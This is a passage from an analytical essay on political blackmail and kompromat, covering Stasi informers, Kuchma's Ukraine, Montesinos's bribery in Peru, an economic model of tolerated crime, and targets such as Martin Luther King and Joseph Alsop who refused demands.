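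Willing informers also supplied the Stasi with compromising material on themselves as they worked. Ulrich Schröter, in Henke and Engelmann, notes that many files had a separate list of things that tied the informer to the ministry, such as signed receipts for gifts and reports he had written by hand or on his own typewriter. Officers called these *Faustpfänder*, pledges held as security, and their purpose was to stop him from leaving. Schröter points out that the pledges would have been unnecessary if the relationship had rested purely on conviction.

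Officers did not need compromising material to recruit an informer, because his work for them would create it. Someone who joined out of belief or for a little money could find, some years later, that he was open to blackmail for having informed on his friends.

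## Bribery and shared guilt as a system of rule in Ukraine and Peru

The Stasi could blackmail its informers over what they had done for it. In the 1990s, the rulers of Ukraine and Peru similarly controlled much of their countries' elites through the crimes those elites had committed. President Leonid Kuchma's government in Ukraine let people enrich themselves illegally and kept records of it, while Vladimiro Montesinos in Peru paid people to commit crimes.

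### Ukraine's blackmail state

In 2001 the American political scientist Keith Darden published an article on how Kuchma governed through blackmail. The Ukrainian writer Mykola Riabchuk (2005), in *Возможно ли пошатнуть "шантажистское государство"?* ("Can the 'Blackmail State' Be Shaken?"), thinks Darden was the first to call such a regime a "blackmail state".

The system Darden describes has three elements. Leaders tolerated and even encouraged corruption among the elite. Agencies under the president tracked who was breaking the law and built up files. The authorities then used these files to prosecute people who disobeyed, while leaving loyal people alone. Darden wrote that the president took his payment "not in cash but in obedience". Bekele, an Ethiopian commentator, reprinted the passage because it reminded him of his own government.

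This tolerance had limits. The notes to *The Integrity of Corrupt States*, Darden's longer 2008 study, mention recordings in which the tax and security chiefs told Kuchma about people who had taken more than their share or taken something without permission.

An allegation could also go unused until its target became inconvenient. Yulia Tymoshenko, then a minister, denied that her former energy company had links with Pavlo Lazarenko, a disgraced prime minister, but few people believed her. Gorchinskaya argued in *The tool and the art of kompromat* that Tymoshenko was about to lose her job because powerful people had decided that she had to go, and that the allegation was useful to them but was not the reason.

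Kuchma used the files to demand votes from the collective-farm heads, threatening them with jail. The news site Ukrainska Pravda dated the recorded orders to the weeks between the two rounds of the 1999 presidential election, according to Kyiv Post's *New Tape Translation of Kuchma Allegedly Ordering Falsification of Presidential Election Returns*. The New York Times' *New Tapes Appear With Threats by Ukraine's President* quotes Kuchma as saying that officials whose districts fell short would lose their jobs after the election, "all the way down to the village".

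Traynor (2001), in *Ukraine leader accused of poll blackmail*, quotes a similar order telling Mykola Azarov, the head of the tax authority, to warn his subordinates in the districts and regions that they "either get the votes or go to jail". If the recording is genuine, the officers who delivered the threat were themselves threatened with jail. Traynor reported that foreign experts thought the tapes authentic. However, Ukrainian courts never accepted them as evidence, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Yanukovych-Gate Unfolds After Ukrainian Elections*.

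To carry out a threat of prosecution, Kuchma needed police to make the arrest, a prosecutor to bring the case and a judge to convict. He also needed all of them to leave a guilty man alone if he delivered the votes. Kuchma could not have guaranteed either result if Ukraine's courts had been independent, but they were not. The U.S. Department of State's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 1999* describes political interference in the judicial process that year.

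Ukraine's laws probably made the files easy to fill. Riabchuk (2018), in *Специфічна сила «слабкої держави»* ("The Peculiar Strength of a 'Weak State'"), describes a legal grey zone after independence, with dozens of laws that were contradictory, incomplete or absurd. Few people can have run a large farm or business for long without breaking one of them. He also explains why a president would want such a system. The Communist Party had directed Soviet institutions and punished officials who disobeyed. After it was banned, nobody made ministries and local authorities work together, and blackmail partly replaced party discipline.

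### Pressure that needed no secret

Ukrainian officials could also hurt people on whom they had no compromising material. In *Scare Tactics On the Rise In Ukraine*, a printer who had produced 900,000 copies of a book about Tymoshenko, by then an opposition leader, says that the tax authorities visited his office more than 100 times and sent warnings to his clients. Inspections take up a business's time and drive away customers even if the inspectors find no offence. *Negotiating the News*, a Human Rights Watch report on Ukrainian television, says that disobedient broadcasters and newspapers also faced legal action and had licences withdrawn.

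Kuchma put similar pressure on parliament. In 1996 he got deputies to adopt his version of the constitution by threatening to dissolve parliament, which Riabchuk says he had no legal power to do. The threat worked without a file on anyone, which makes Kuchma's other successes harder to interpret. A deputy or mayor who gave way to him may have feared an inspection or a dismissal more than what was in their file.

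Later prosecutors apparently invented offences when they needed them. *Ukraine's blackmail system* (Kuzio, 2014) describes the arrest of Isabella Kirichenko under President Viktor Yanukovych, who took office in 2010. She spent three months in prison and one under house arrest on charges of fraud and forgery. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her husband supplied evidence linking Tymoshenko to a murder. Kuzio, a severe critic of Yanukovych, calls the charges trumped up. If he is right, the authorities used her as a hostage, which gave them the same kind of leverage as a compromising secret.

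Vasyl Onopenko, the chairman of Ukraine's Supreme Court, did not stand for another term in 2011. Kuzio, in *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges in Ukraine*, reports a claim by unnamed Ukrainian experts that in exchange the authorities dropped criminal charges against his daughter, her former husband and his son-in-law. Onopenko could have had other reasons to leave.

### Why a government might want its citizens to be guilty

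Choy uses public opinion to explain why a government this ruthless would spend money on collecting evidence of crimes when it could seemingly just take money and votes from anyone. Governments find it easier to punish people if the public approves, because citizens then supply information, shun the offender and don't revolt. After the Easter Rising of 1916 in Dublin, most Irish people at first supported the British government against the rebels, but they turned against it when it executed the rebels' leaders, a punishment they thought too harsh.

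Choy also assumes that people want criminals punished even if the punishment does nobody any material good. A government that reveals a person's crime can therefore punish him more severely than it could an innocent person. It can also demand more from him for keeping quiet. If it cares only about its own revenue, it may prefer to have criminals to blackmail.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each citizen earns 100 if nobody commits crimes. If everybody does, legal income falls to 80 each, but each offender gains 10 from crime. The police catch one offender in four, and exposure would cost an offender 44.

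If the government exposes everyone it catches, a potential offender expects to lose a quarter of 44, or 11. That is more than the 10 he would gain, so nobody offends. With a maximum tax rate of 20 per cent, the government collects 20 from each citizen.

The government could instead demand 36 from each offender it catches, in return for silence. The offender pays because he would lose more if exposed. Before he is caught, he expects to pay only 9 on average, so crime is still worth committing. The government now collects 16 in tax and 9 in payments, or 25 per citizen, for the same spending on police. The combined income of citizens and government has fallen from 100 to 90, but the government's share has grown.

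As long as policing costs the same either way, tolerating crime pays if

t × m < B

where t is the highest tax rate the government can collect, m is the legal income that crime destroys per citizen, and B is the average payment per citizen. In the example, the government gives up 4 in tax to gain 9. If it could tax at 60 per cent, it would give up 12 to gain 9, and would do better to stop the crime. Hence Choy's first prediction, that kompromat regimes should appear where fiscal capacity, the ability to collect taxes, is low.

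His prediction about police capacity, the ability to detect crime cheaply, is more surprising. When detection is very expensive, a government cannot afford to deter crime and merely extorts money from the few offenders it catches. With moderate police capacity, it deters crime to have more income to tax. But when detection becomes very cheap, tolerating crime can become profitable again. This happens if offenders don't have enough money to match the harm they would suffer from exposure. Each payment is then smaller than the punishment it replaces, so the government catches more people to compensate, and benefits more from cheap detection. It ends up spending more on police than it would need to stop crime altogether.

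Because the rich can pay more, a government may tolerate their crimes while deterring the same crimes by the poor. A government that relies on blackmail also has more reason to improve its police than its tax offices, and this can keep the system in place for a long time.

### What Choy has not tested

Choy supports the model with examples, not statistical tests. He suggests Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and Germany under Bismarck as possible cases of moderate police capacity, but he measured neither. His main evidence is the Soviet legacy. The Soviet Union had a huge secret police and almost no tax administration, and Russia did not start issuing taxpayer numbers until 1998.

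This explanation does not easily account for the Baltic states, which inherited much the same legacy. Darden reports in his notes, citing the historian Mark Kramer, that the KGB archives in Lithuania were full of offences the authorities had never acted on. Yet Riabchuk names the Baltic countries among those that replaced their old institutions and discredited the secret services instead of reviving them. He attributes the difference largely to political will, which was scarcer in Ukraine. The Soviet legacy may have made a blackmail state possible, but what politicians did after 1991 evidently mattered too.

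Darden's results also complicate any test based on tax revenue. He analysed 132 countries and studied Ukraine in detail, and concluded that closely monitored graft can make a state effective at collecting taxes. Choy's fiscal capacity is what a government could collect without blackmail, so Darden's finding need not contradict him. If blackmail frightens tax officials into working harder, a country with low capacity could still end up with healthy revenue. Comparing revenue alone could therefore make Choy's theory look wrong even if it is correct.

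Choy also assumes that a government takes no more from offenders than they expect. He argues that if it took too much from those it caught, others would eventually hear of it and stop committing crimes. But the people who pay have good reason to keep quiet, so the news might take years to spread. The Kirichenko case poses another problem for the model. If officials can make false charges believable, innocent people are nearly as profitable as guilty ones, and a government no longer needs to tolerate real crime.

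### What Montesinos paid

Kuchma's officials could wait for people to break the law, but Montesinos usually bribed them himself and kept the evidence. The economist John McMillan pointed out in an interview with Felch and Montgomery, in *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, that officials normally take bribes to get rich, whereas Montesinos paid them to gain political control. McMillan and Zoido used Montesinos's receipts, videotapes and contracts to work out what that control cost between 1998 and 2000, when Montesinos was trying to get President Alberto Fujimori re-elected for a third term.

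| Whom he paid | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Largest television channel | $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of those involved. Even if the true total were several times higher, the judges would still have cost less than television.

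Montesinos could control Congress cheaply because he did not need to buy all of it. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid 17 of the other 69 members, twelve to join Fujimori's party and five to stay in the opposition and inform on their colleagues. The new majority had two votes to spare, so no single member could demand a fortune by threatening to switch back. Ruby Rodríguez was paid the most, $50,000 a month, after holding out for three weeks. Her husband, a mayor, advised her throughout, and McMillan and Zoido suspect that the money bought his support as well.

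A television owner was in a much stronger position, because one independent channel with a large audience could tell the whole country what the others were hiding. Montesinos therefore had to buy every widely watched channel. McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government. The size of the bribes supports this, though it also reflects how few channels there were and how much richer their owners were than judges. Montesinos worried less about newspapers. "What is a 20,000 print run?" he said of *La República*, which he did not bribe.

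### How he enforced illegal deals

Montesinos could not go to court to enforce a bribe, so he relied mainly on monthly instalments to hold congressmen to their promises. Mario González Inga received $20,000 a month and promised to support Fujimori's party for five years. The payments would have totalled $1.2 million over that period, and changing sides would have lost him whatever remained. If he had been paid everything at the start, he could have kept the money and voted as he liked.

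Montesinos also paid people more than he had to. When he offered one congressman $5,000 a month, the man replied that he spent that in a week and wanted $20,000. Montesinos agreed. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he may have overpaid so that people had a reason to keep dealing with him. He also checked that he was getting what he paid for. His staff monitored television around the clock and timed how much coverage each politician received and how much of it was favourable.

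The congressmen who changed parties each signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party, and a "commitment of honour" on congressional notepaper. González Inga's commitment says that he will take instructions from "the bearer of this document". A contract with Channel 2 likewise calls Montesinos only "the Contractor", and he kept the sole copy. The contract also required the channel to give him a letter of credit equal to each monthly payment, which he would destroy once the channel had done its work. These papers could ruin the people who signed them, but they did not name Montesinos.

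The tapes were different because they showed Montesinos handing over the money. He told some visitors that he was filming them. But releasing a tape to punish a disobedient congressman would have published proof of his own crime. The tapes were therefore of little use in ordinary disputes, which he could handle by stopping the payments. McMillan and Zoido see them as a threat for when the whole network was collapsing and people began to turn against him.

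Each side could incriminate the other, but while Montesinos was in power, the people he bribed were more exposed than he was. A congressman who wanted to denounce him would have needed a judge to hear the case and a television channel to report it, and Montesinos was paying many of the judges and nearly all the channels. Honest judges who knew about corrupt colleagues faced the same problem. The popular tabloids, some of which charged him $3,000 or more for a front-page headline, would have been ready to smear anyone who spoke out.

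### Why sexual blackmail was a minor tool

After Montesinos's arrest, judges gave dozens of his sexual recordings to the Roman Catholic Church to return to the people who appeared in them. More than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges over their dealings with his network. This comparison suggests that bribery was far more common than sexual blackmail, but it is rough, since some sexual tapes may have disappeared and their targets had no reason to come forward.

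Bribery also suited Montesinos better than sexual blackmail. A person in a sexual recording gained only silence by obeying and would have been glad to see him fall, whereas a congressman taking $20,000 a month would have lost that income. Because the bribe was a serious crime, exposure threatened the congressman with prison as well as embarrassment. Montesinos could create such evidence against almost anyone willing to take money, without waiting for a private indiscretion.

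### Baruch Ivcher's television channel

Baruch Ivcher, an Israeli-born businessman with Peruvian citizenship, was the majority owner of Channel 2, Peru's second-largest television station. The station had been friendly to the government, but in 1997 it began broadcasting investigations. One reported that the intelligence service had tortured its own agents for talking to the press. Another used Montesinos's tax returns to show that he earned far more than his government salary.

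Foreigners could not legally own a television channel. After the interior ministry took away Ivcher's citizenship, a compliant judge gave control of the channel to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos, and it began broadcasting propaganda for Fujimori. A receipt for $5,000 survives from a judge whom McMillan and Zoido connect with the case. Ivcher also lost much of his wealth. The government used its control over passports and courts against him and did not need a damaging secret.

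Ivcher said he had refused $19 million that would have given the government a veto over his news programmes. That was more than three years of the $500,000 a month that Montesinos later paid for the same channel. Either an independent owner was much more expensive to bribe than a dependent one, or Ivcher remembered the offer as larger than it was.

The reprisal hurt the government politically. People demonstrated noisily in Lima, and Peru's Catholic bishops called the loss of his citizenship "illegal and dangerous". The US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning Peru's interference with the press. After the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held a hearing on the case, Fujimori withdrew Peru from the court's jurisdiction. McMillan and Zoido think this experience strengthened the other owners' bargaining position, because everyone had now seen that silencing a channel by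 force did the government serious political harm.

Montesinos still paid bribes to Channel 2 after seizing it from Ivcher. In November 1999 he signed a contract to pay the new owners, Samuel and Mendel Winter, $500,000 a month, although they owed their position to him and had seen how he treated Ivcher. The next month he put another $3 million into the company in return for 27 per cent of its shares. Perhaps he did not trust fear alone to keep them loyal, or perhaps the Winters had realised that he could hardly risk seizing the same channel again.

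### Compromising material without money, office or police

In both countries the people who held the compromising material also controlled budgets, jobs and the police. If a private thief had stolen Kuchma's files on the farm heads, he could have published them, but he could not have jailed anyone or kept anyone out of jail. Publication does limited damage where voters already assume that officials steal, for the reason Hübert and Little give in their model of reputation. A file on someone believed to be honest would have been more useful to the thief.

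Montesinos's tapes would have been worth more to a thief, because Peruvians suspected their government of corruption but had no proof. Most of the tapes, however, would not have existed without his money. He probably had nothing so damaging on most of the opposition members until they took their first payment. Someone with no money or favours to offer depends on what his targets have already done, and many will have done nothing very bad.

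The targets' wealth and position also affected how much they resented the arrangement. Darden thought the Ukrainian system could sustain itself, because officials liked their illegal incomes and risked prosecution if they tried to leave. In his essay on the blackmail state, written before the 2004 presidential election, Riabchuk objected that growing blackmail was turning many of Ukraine's rich businessmen, the oligarchs, into the president's secret opponents. They had made their fortunes and now wanted to be respectable abroad and safe from his whims. Both men could be right about different people, since a district official with no other income had less reason to want a change.

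The threat of prosecution also had limits, because a file lost much of its power when voters put its target out of reach of the police and courts by electing them. Riabchuk notes that the authorities had to release one opposition politician, Andriy Shkil, from prison after voters in the Lviv region elected him to parliament. He adds that thousands of people had voted for Tymoshenko simply to protect her from Kuchma.

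Montesinos's hold over Fujimori, his boss, is the best candidate for a case in which compromising material worked without superior force. McMillan and Zoido write that Fujimori could not dismiss Montesinos because the tapes could destroy the president. But Fujimori had entered politics without a party, and he relied on Montesinos for his links with the army and later for his majority in Congress. He might have kept Montesinos even without the tapes. By the time Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, in September 2000, the Kouri tape was public and had made Montesinos a liability, so we cannot tell from the threat which of these reasons had protected him before.

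## Targets who refused and what release did to them

When a target refuses, the holder has to decide whether to use the file. The FBI's envoy backed off when the Senate aide Roy Elson refused, but the Peruvian broadcaster Baruch Ivcher lost his channel after refusing. Refusing makes sense for a target who expects the holder to back off or expects exposure whatever he does (r − s is small), who would lose little by exposure (L is small), or who would have to give up too much to avoid it (D is large).

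### Martin Luther King

The FBI began investigating King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), in 1962 because it suspected two of his advisers were communists. By the end of 1963 it wanted to bring down King himself. The National Archives' *Findings on MLK Assassination*, the report of a House committee that investigated his murder, describes a conference on 23 December at which officials discussed how to neutralise him as a leader. Less than two weeks later William Sullivan, the head of domestic intelligence, authorised a proposal to promote a new Black leader to take over after King's fall.

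Agents hid microphones in King's hotel rooms, starting with the Willard in Washington in January 1964, and recorded evidence of extramarital affairs. They kept this up for two years, until Hoover and his deputy grew nervous about a Senate inquiry into electronic surveillance.

On 18 November 1964 Hoover told reporters that King was the country's "most notorious liar". King answered that Hoover had apparently faltered under the burdens of his office, and Hoover complained to his staff that the bureau was never "taking the aggressive". David Garrow's *The FBI and Martin Luther King, Jr* (1981) recounts that Sullivan, perhaps in response, had the FBI laboratory make a tape of "highlights" from the hotel recordings. Sullivan then wrote King an anonymous letter on paper without a watermark, posing as a disappointed Black American. He called King a fraud, said the public would soon know what he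 was, and gave him 34 days to do the "one thing left". An agent flew to Miami with the package and posted it on 21 November, 34 days before Christmas.

The House committee thought Sullivan was clearly suggesting that King kill himself. Sullivan's division was also looking for ways to get other Black leaders to remove King from the movement, so he might have settled for King's resignation. Complying would have meant giving up either his life or his life's work. Sullivan later testified that Hoover had authorised the letter and that he himself had opposed it because it put future surveillance of King at risk. But a copy turned up in Sullivan's files, and he had broken with Hoover by the time he testified. The committee could not establish who was responsible.

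At first the threat failed because nobody opened the package. It reached the SCLC's office in Atlanta within days, but the staff put it aside with other tapes for Coretta King because she liked to have recordings of her husband's speeches. She found the letter on 5 January 1965, eleven days after the deadline. Until then King did not know about the threat, and Sullivan could not tell whether he was defying it.

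The FBI did not wait for the deadline either. By 25 November Cartha DeLoach had offered a surveillance transcript to Benjamin Bradlee, Newsweek's Washington bureau chief. On 1 December King and Hoover met to make peace. While James McCartney of the Chicago Daily News waited outside Hoover's office, an FBI official showed him photographs of King leaving a motel with a woman.

This gave King little reason to obey even after he had read the letter. The people threatening to expose him were already trying to, and he had no sign that they would stop, so r − s was small.

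### Why the newspapers did not print it

Bradlee and McCartney turned the material down. Other officials approached journalists at the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and several Southern papers, without success. An agent urged Eugene Patterson, the editor of the Atlanta Constitution, to send a photographer to a Florida airport to catch King with a woman. Patterson said his paper did not want to print that sort of news, and he refused again when the agent repeated the suggestion a few days later. By the spring of 1965 DeLoach's office had apparently given up.

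Patterson's reason was probably common, since American newspapers in the 1960s seldom reported on the sex lives of public men. Printing the story would also have been risky, because DeLoach was assuring civil rights leaders that the FBI was not leaking anything about King, and editors could hardly have counted on him to confirm it. According to Jay Richard Kennedy, a novelist and CIA source, the editors of a major Black magazine knew the details and decided not to publish them. Kennedy feared that exposure would set the civil rights movement back years.

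In these years the FBI could not find a major newspaper willing to print the hotel material, although it had allies in the press. Its St Louis office regarded the publisher of the Globe-Democrat and one of his reporters as key outlets for stories it wanted in print, and the House committee concluded that the FBI's manipulation of the media had added to public hostility towards King.

The FBI had more success circulating the material privately. On 21 December 1964 it sent a report on King's "personal conduct" to the White House, the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. It briefed the American ambassador to Norway just before King arrived in Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize. When agents learned from a wiretap that Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York might give the SCLC $250,000, Sullivan endorsed a plan to brief him too. FBI officials also told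 Baptist leaders and the general secretary of the National Council of Churches about King's private life.

The results are hard to judge. According to press clippings in the FBI's files, the bureau approached Cardinal Francis Spellman of New York but failed to prevent King's audience with the pope. In 1976 Cardinal John Cody of Chicago said he could not recall any agreement with the bureau to "hold down" King there, although FBI records showed that the head of its Chicago office had visited him in February 1966.

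FBI officials reported some successes. DeLoach wrote that Roy Wilkins, the head of the NAACP, had offered to help ease King into retirement, and Sullivan made similar claims about the National Council's general secretary and Ralph McGill, the Atlanta Constitution's publisher. But Wilkins said he had gone to DeLoach to ask for an end to the smears, and Patterson said McGill had been so angry at Sullivan's approach that he wanted to warn King's father. Sullivan's staff suggested that Wilkins gather the country's Black leaders to hear the tape, but DeLoach did not pursue the idea. He probably would have if Wilkins had really offered to help. DeLoach's own memo of their conversation, which a lawyer read out in the Church Committee's *Testimony of Courtney Evans and Cartha DeLoach*, does not suggest that the two men were allies. It records DeLoach saying that "if King wanted war" the FBI would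 give it to him.

### What the pressure did to King

King guessed at once that the tape came from the FBI. "They are out to break me," he told a friend on a line the bureau was tapping. Agents in Atlanta heard how distressed he was, learned that he was resting at a private address, and called in a false alarm to send fire engines there. On 11 January two of his closest colleagues, Andrew Young and Ralph Abernathy, met DeLoach, who told them the FBI had no interest in King's personal life.

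King evidently expected publicity to do serious damage, so a low opinion of the danger does not explain his refusal. In November, James Farmer, another civil rights leader, had told him what reporters were hearing and said he would forget about it. King denied the stories but asked Farmer not to forget, because publication would hurt the whole movement even if they were untrue.

King led the voting-rights campaign in Selma, Alabama, that spring. He also brought Stanley Levison, the adviser whom the FBI suspected most, back into his circle. About twenty months earlier, he had cut most of his direct contact with Levison after politer warnings from the government. The tape convinced him that he had let the bureau drive them apart, and he told Levison, "I have decided I am going to work completely in the open."

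In 1967 King turned publicly against the Vietnam War. In APM Reports' *King's FBI File*, Garrow says King was a greater political threat to the government in the last year of his life than ever before.

Coretta King had heard part of the tape, so the FBI could no longer threaten to surprise her with it. Hoover described the material to Atlanta's police chief, who warned Martin Luther King's father. Kennedy tried to persuade Farmer and Whitney Young of the Urban League to make King step aside, but neither endorsed the idea.

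The worst allegation against King appeared long after his death, when Garrow (2019) published FBI documents claiming that he had looked on and laughed while another minister raped a woman in a Washington hotel room. Historians cannot check this without the recording. According to the journalist Kunzelman, a 1977 court order keeps the surveillance records sealed until 31 January 2027. The government released more than 240,000 pages in July 2025, which WHYY's *Trump administration releases FBI records on Martin Luther King Jr* described as previously sealed. But the New Journal and Guide reported that the court refused on 18 November 2025 to open the surveillance files early. The Amsterdam News (2025) noted that King's children had objected to the releases because Hoover's FBI had hounded their father.

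### Joseph Alsop in Moscow

The columnist Joseph Alsop, unlike King, was threatened in person and in time to act on it. He was a fierce critic of the Soviet Union. In February 1957, during his reporting trip to Moscow, the KGB photographed him with a man. Its officers confronted him with the pictures and proposed that he help them.

Alsop told Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador and an old friend, who got him out of the country quickly. He then wrote the CIA a statement covering his sexual history as well as the night in the hotel. This disclosure made him useless to the KGB as a secret agent. The KGB could still publish what it had, but it could no longer threaten to tell American officials something they didn't know. An East German could escape recruitment by the Stasi in a similar way, by telling his colleagues about its visit.

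Alsop also had much to lose by obeying. He would have had to work secretly for a government he had spent years attacking, and the KGB would then have had proof of that work too.

Telling the CIA also put Alsop at risk, because Hoover now had the story too. In 1959 Alsop was accusing the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. That year Hoover discussed the Moscow story with the attorney general, William Rogers, who wanted other senior officials to know about it. Alsop kept criticising the administration.

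Around 1970, several journalists and acquaintances of Alsop's received the photographs by post, presumably from the KGB. One recipient was the humorist Art Buchwald, who had just written a Broadway play mocking a columnist very like Alsop. Neither Buchwald nor anyone else used them. Alsop considered announcing that he was homosexual to end the harassment but decided against it, and he kept his column until he retired in 1974.

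The KGB waited about thirteen years to circulate the pictures of Alsop, which suggests it gained little from punishing his refusal. He could not have known this in 1957. The American government was dismissing homosexual employees in that decade, and he had every reason to expect ruin. The size of the demand and the ambassador's help explain his refusal better than any confidence that the KGB was bluffing.

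### The Sukarno film

According to a much-repeated story, the KGB filmed President Sukarno of Indonesia with several women in Moscow, then showed him the film to blackmail him. He was supposedly delighted and asked for copies to show at home. Versions of the story differ, and nobody has produced the film. It should count as legend unless better evidence appears.

The evidence for an American forgery is better. Joseph Burkholder Smith, a former CIA officer, wrote in his memoirs that the agency heard rumours in the 1950s about Sukarno and a blonde Soviet flight attendant. By his account, the CIA spread the story that she was a Soviet agent with a hold over Sukarno, and tried to make a pornographic film and photographs with a man disguised as him. Smith took part in the operation and may have embellished it, but his account does not flatter the CIA. Sukarno stayed in power for years afterwards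 and lost it in the 1960s because of a struggle with the army.

The legend is popular because it makes the logic of blackmail plain. A man who enjoys the film has an L of zero or less, so the holder can demand nothing from him. Sukarno could plausibly have reacted this way, since he had several wives and did not hide his interest in women. But the CIA evidently expected the flight attendant story to hurt him. It emphasised foreign control more than the sex, and Indonesians who accepted his womanising might still have objected to a president whom Moscow could blackmail.

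### A prosecutor and three critics in Russia

Yuri Skuratov, Russia's prosecutor general, was investigating corruption in the Kremlin in early 1999. On 1 February, President Boris Yeltsin's chief of staff showed him a video of two prostitutes with a man who looked like Skuratov. Skuratov signed a resignation letter, citing his health.

The upper house of parliament had to approve his departure, however, and many of the regional governors who sat in it were at odds with Yeltsin. On 17 March Skuratov told them that he had resigned under pressure and was willing to stay. They voted 142 to 6 to keep him. That night state television broadcast the video.

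Vladimir Putin, then head of the FSB, the main successor to the KGB, told journalists that the man in the broadcast video was Skuratov. Skuratov had given in before the broadcast, but only in private, and afterwards he fought to keep his post. Nextgov's *What to Do When the Russian Government Wants to Blackmail You* lists him among the targets who gave in and wrongly says that he stepped down soon after the broadcast. Yeltsin suspended him in April 1999, and the upper house refused twice more to dismiss him before agreeing in April 2000, by 133 votes to 10, a few weeks after Putin had won the presidency. Prosecutors closed the Kremlin case that December.

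Skuratov's first decision fits the model well, since he expected to lose less by resigning quietly than by appearing on television. But he could not complete the bargain alone, because the upper house had to approve his resignation. Once it refused, the people holding the tape had no more reason to withhold it. The broadcast damaged Skuratov, but the president removed him, using the power to suspend him and, after the election, greater influence over the governors.

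Ilya Yashin instead told his own story before anyone could release a recording. In August 2008 he was 25 and a leader of an opposition youth group. A woman he was dating took him to a Moscow flat where a second woman was waiting. He had sex with both, but became suspicious and left when they brought out cocaine and sex toys. Nearly two years later he saw an online video of Mikhail Fishman, the editor of Newsweek's Russian edition, taking cocaine beside one of the same women. Yashin then wrote a detailed public account of his evening at the flat.

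According to Nextgov, no pictures of him had appeared by 2019. His own account had used up most of their news value and had let him say that he refused the cocaine. But the cameras may also have recorded nothing useful, or the people behind them may have lost interest. He went on to win a seat on a Moscow district council, but in December 2022 a court sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison for what he had said about the war in Ukraine. He left Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

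Fishman said nothing about his video. He later became an anchor on the independent channel TV Rain and kept criticising the Kremlin. In 2014 a state-controlled outlet showed a nude video of the satirist Victor Shenderovich, who had compared the Sochi Winter Olympics to Hitler's Games of 1936. His marriage and career survived. As far as is known, nobody offered to withhold either man's video in return for anything, so the releases were punishments or attempts to discredit them. Both men were still willing to be critics in public, but Nextgov reports that others have quietly stopped speaking out for fear of what might be released. Such people rarely give interviews about it.

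Russian audiences had by then seen a lot of kompromat. Hübert and Little cite a finding by Alena Ledeneva, a scholar of informal politics in Russia, that smears were so common in 1990s election campaigns that voters eventually stopped reacting to all but the most scandalous. Each release therefore made the next one less damaging, and L fell even for people whose secrets had not been released. A holder could respond by looking for something worse or making it up.

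Ledeneva's finding is about voters, and a spouse or an employer may still react strongly when the public no longer cares. The finding explains little about Skuratov's case, because his fate depended on the president and the governors. But it may partly explain why Shenderovich could still fill theatres.

### Smears with no demand attached

Holders who want to damage someone do not need to threaten them. Under COINTELPRO, FBI agents tried to break up marriages, get people fired and provoke violence between rival groups. They usually concealed the bureau's role, so the victims could not have bargained.

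In April 1970 the FBI's Los Angeles office learned from a wiretap that the American actress Jean Seberg, who had given money to the Black Panther Party, was pregnant. The office asked headquarters for permission to tell gossip columnists, falsely, that the father was a Panther leader, hoping to embarrass her and "cheapen her image" with the public. Headquarters agreed but advised waiting about two months, until the pregnancy was visible, so that nobody would suspect a wiretap.

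A columnist at the Los Angeles Times printed the rumour on 19 May without naming Seberg. Since this was much earlier than headquarters had advised, either the office had ignored the advice or the columnist had heard the story from someone else. Newsweek repeated it in August and named her. Seberg gave birth prematurely that month, and her daughter died two days later. She and her husband, the novelist Romain Gary, sued the magazine in France and won damages.

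Gary said that Seberg tried to kill herself around the anniversary of the baby's death year after year. She died in Paris in 1979, probably by suicide, and within days the FBI admitted that it had planned to spread the rumour. Nobody can say how much of her suffering the rumour caused, and it is less certain that the bureau spread it than that it intended to. The bureau did not gain her obedience. It had never told her to stop supporting the Panthers, so she could not have spared herself by doing so.

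The Stasi called this kind of attack *Zersetzung* (decomposition or corrosion) and set out its forms in Guideline 1/76 of January 1976. East Germany was seeking respect abroad at the time and had reason to avoid political trials that Western newspapers would report.

Under the guideline, officers were to ruin a person's reputation by combining true, checkable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to refute. They were also to destroy the target's self-confidence by arranging failures at work and in social life. Within a group, they were to create mistrust, use members' personal weaknesses to stir up rivalries, and keep people apart, for instance by having them sent to distant jobs. They could use anonymous letters and telephone calls, rumours, and compromising photographs of real or staged encounters, so they could act even against someone on whom they had no kompromat.

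One operation, with the cover name "Inspirator", targeted the Monday Circle, a group of young people in Weimar who met under church protection to discuss peace and the environment. Some were punks, and one of their slogans was "Make cucumber salad out of the state". They collected signatures against stationing missiles in East Germany. The Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Operativer Vorgang „Inspirator“*, a selection from the 848-page file, shows that the Stasi opened the case on 12 January 1984 with the stated aim of "liquidating" the circle.

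Stasi officers secretly searched flats, followed the group's members and used several informers, among them a woman they valued for her motherly manner and many contacts with students. They planned Zersetzung measures to unsettle the members until they left for the West or the group dissolved. In June 1985 the Stasi closed the case as a success.

That was the Stasi's own verdict, and much of the success came from cruder methods. Police arrested the four people it considered the group's initiators, after they wrote leaflets calling for a boycott of local elections. The authorities let other members emigrate because the Stasi had decided that their "negative attitude" would never change. It went on watching those who stayed. The circle was gone, but the Stasi had not made its members loyal citizens, and it had more or less admitted that it couldn't by letting some of them leave.

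### Who could afford to refuse

Comparison with John Vassall suggests that Alsop's escape owed less to his character than it might seem. Vassall could have reported the KGB only to superiors who could dismiss him, whereas Alsop worked for newspapers, not a government, and could go to an ambassador who was his friend. American civil servants were in much the same position as Vassall, because a presidential order of 1953 made "sexual perversion" a ground for dismissal. The government increased the security risk by treating homosexual employees as one, because this gave them a strong reason to hide attempts at blackmail.

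Whether it is safe to report a threat depends on what happens to the person afterwards. Even Alsop's confession reached more people than he wanted, and someone with less powerful friends might have lost his livelihood when Hoover's colleagues heard about it.

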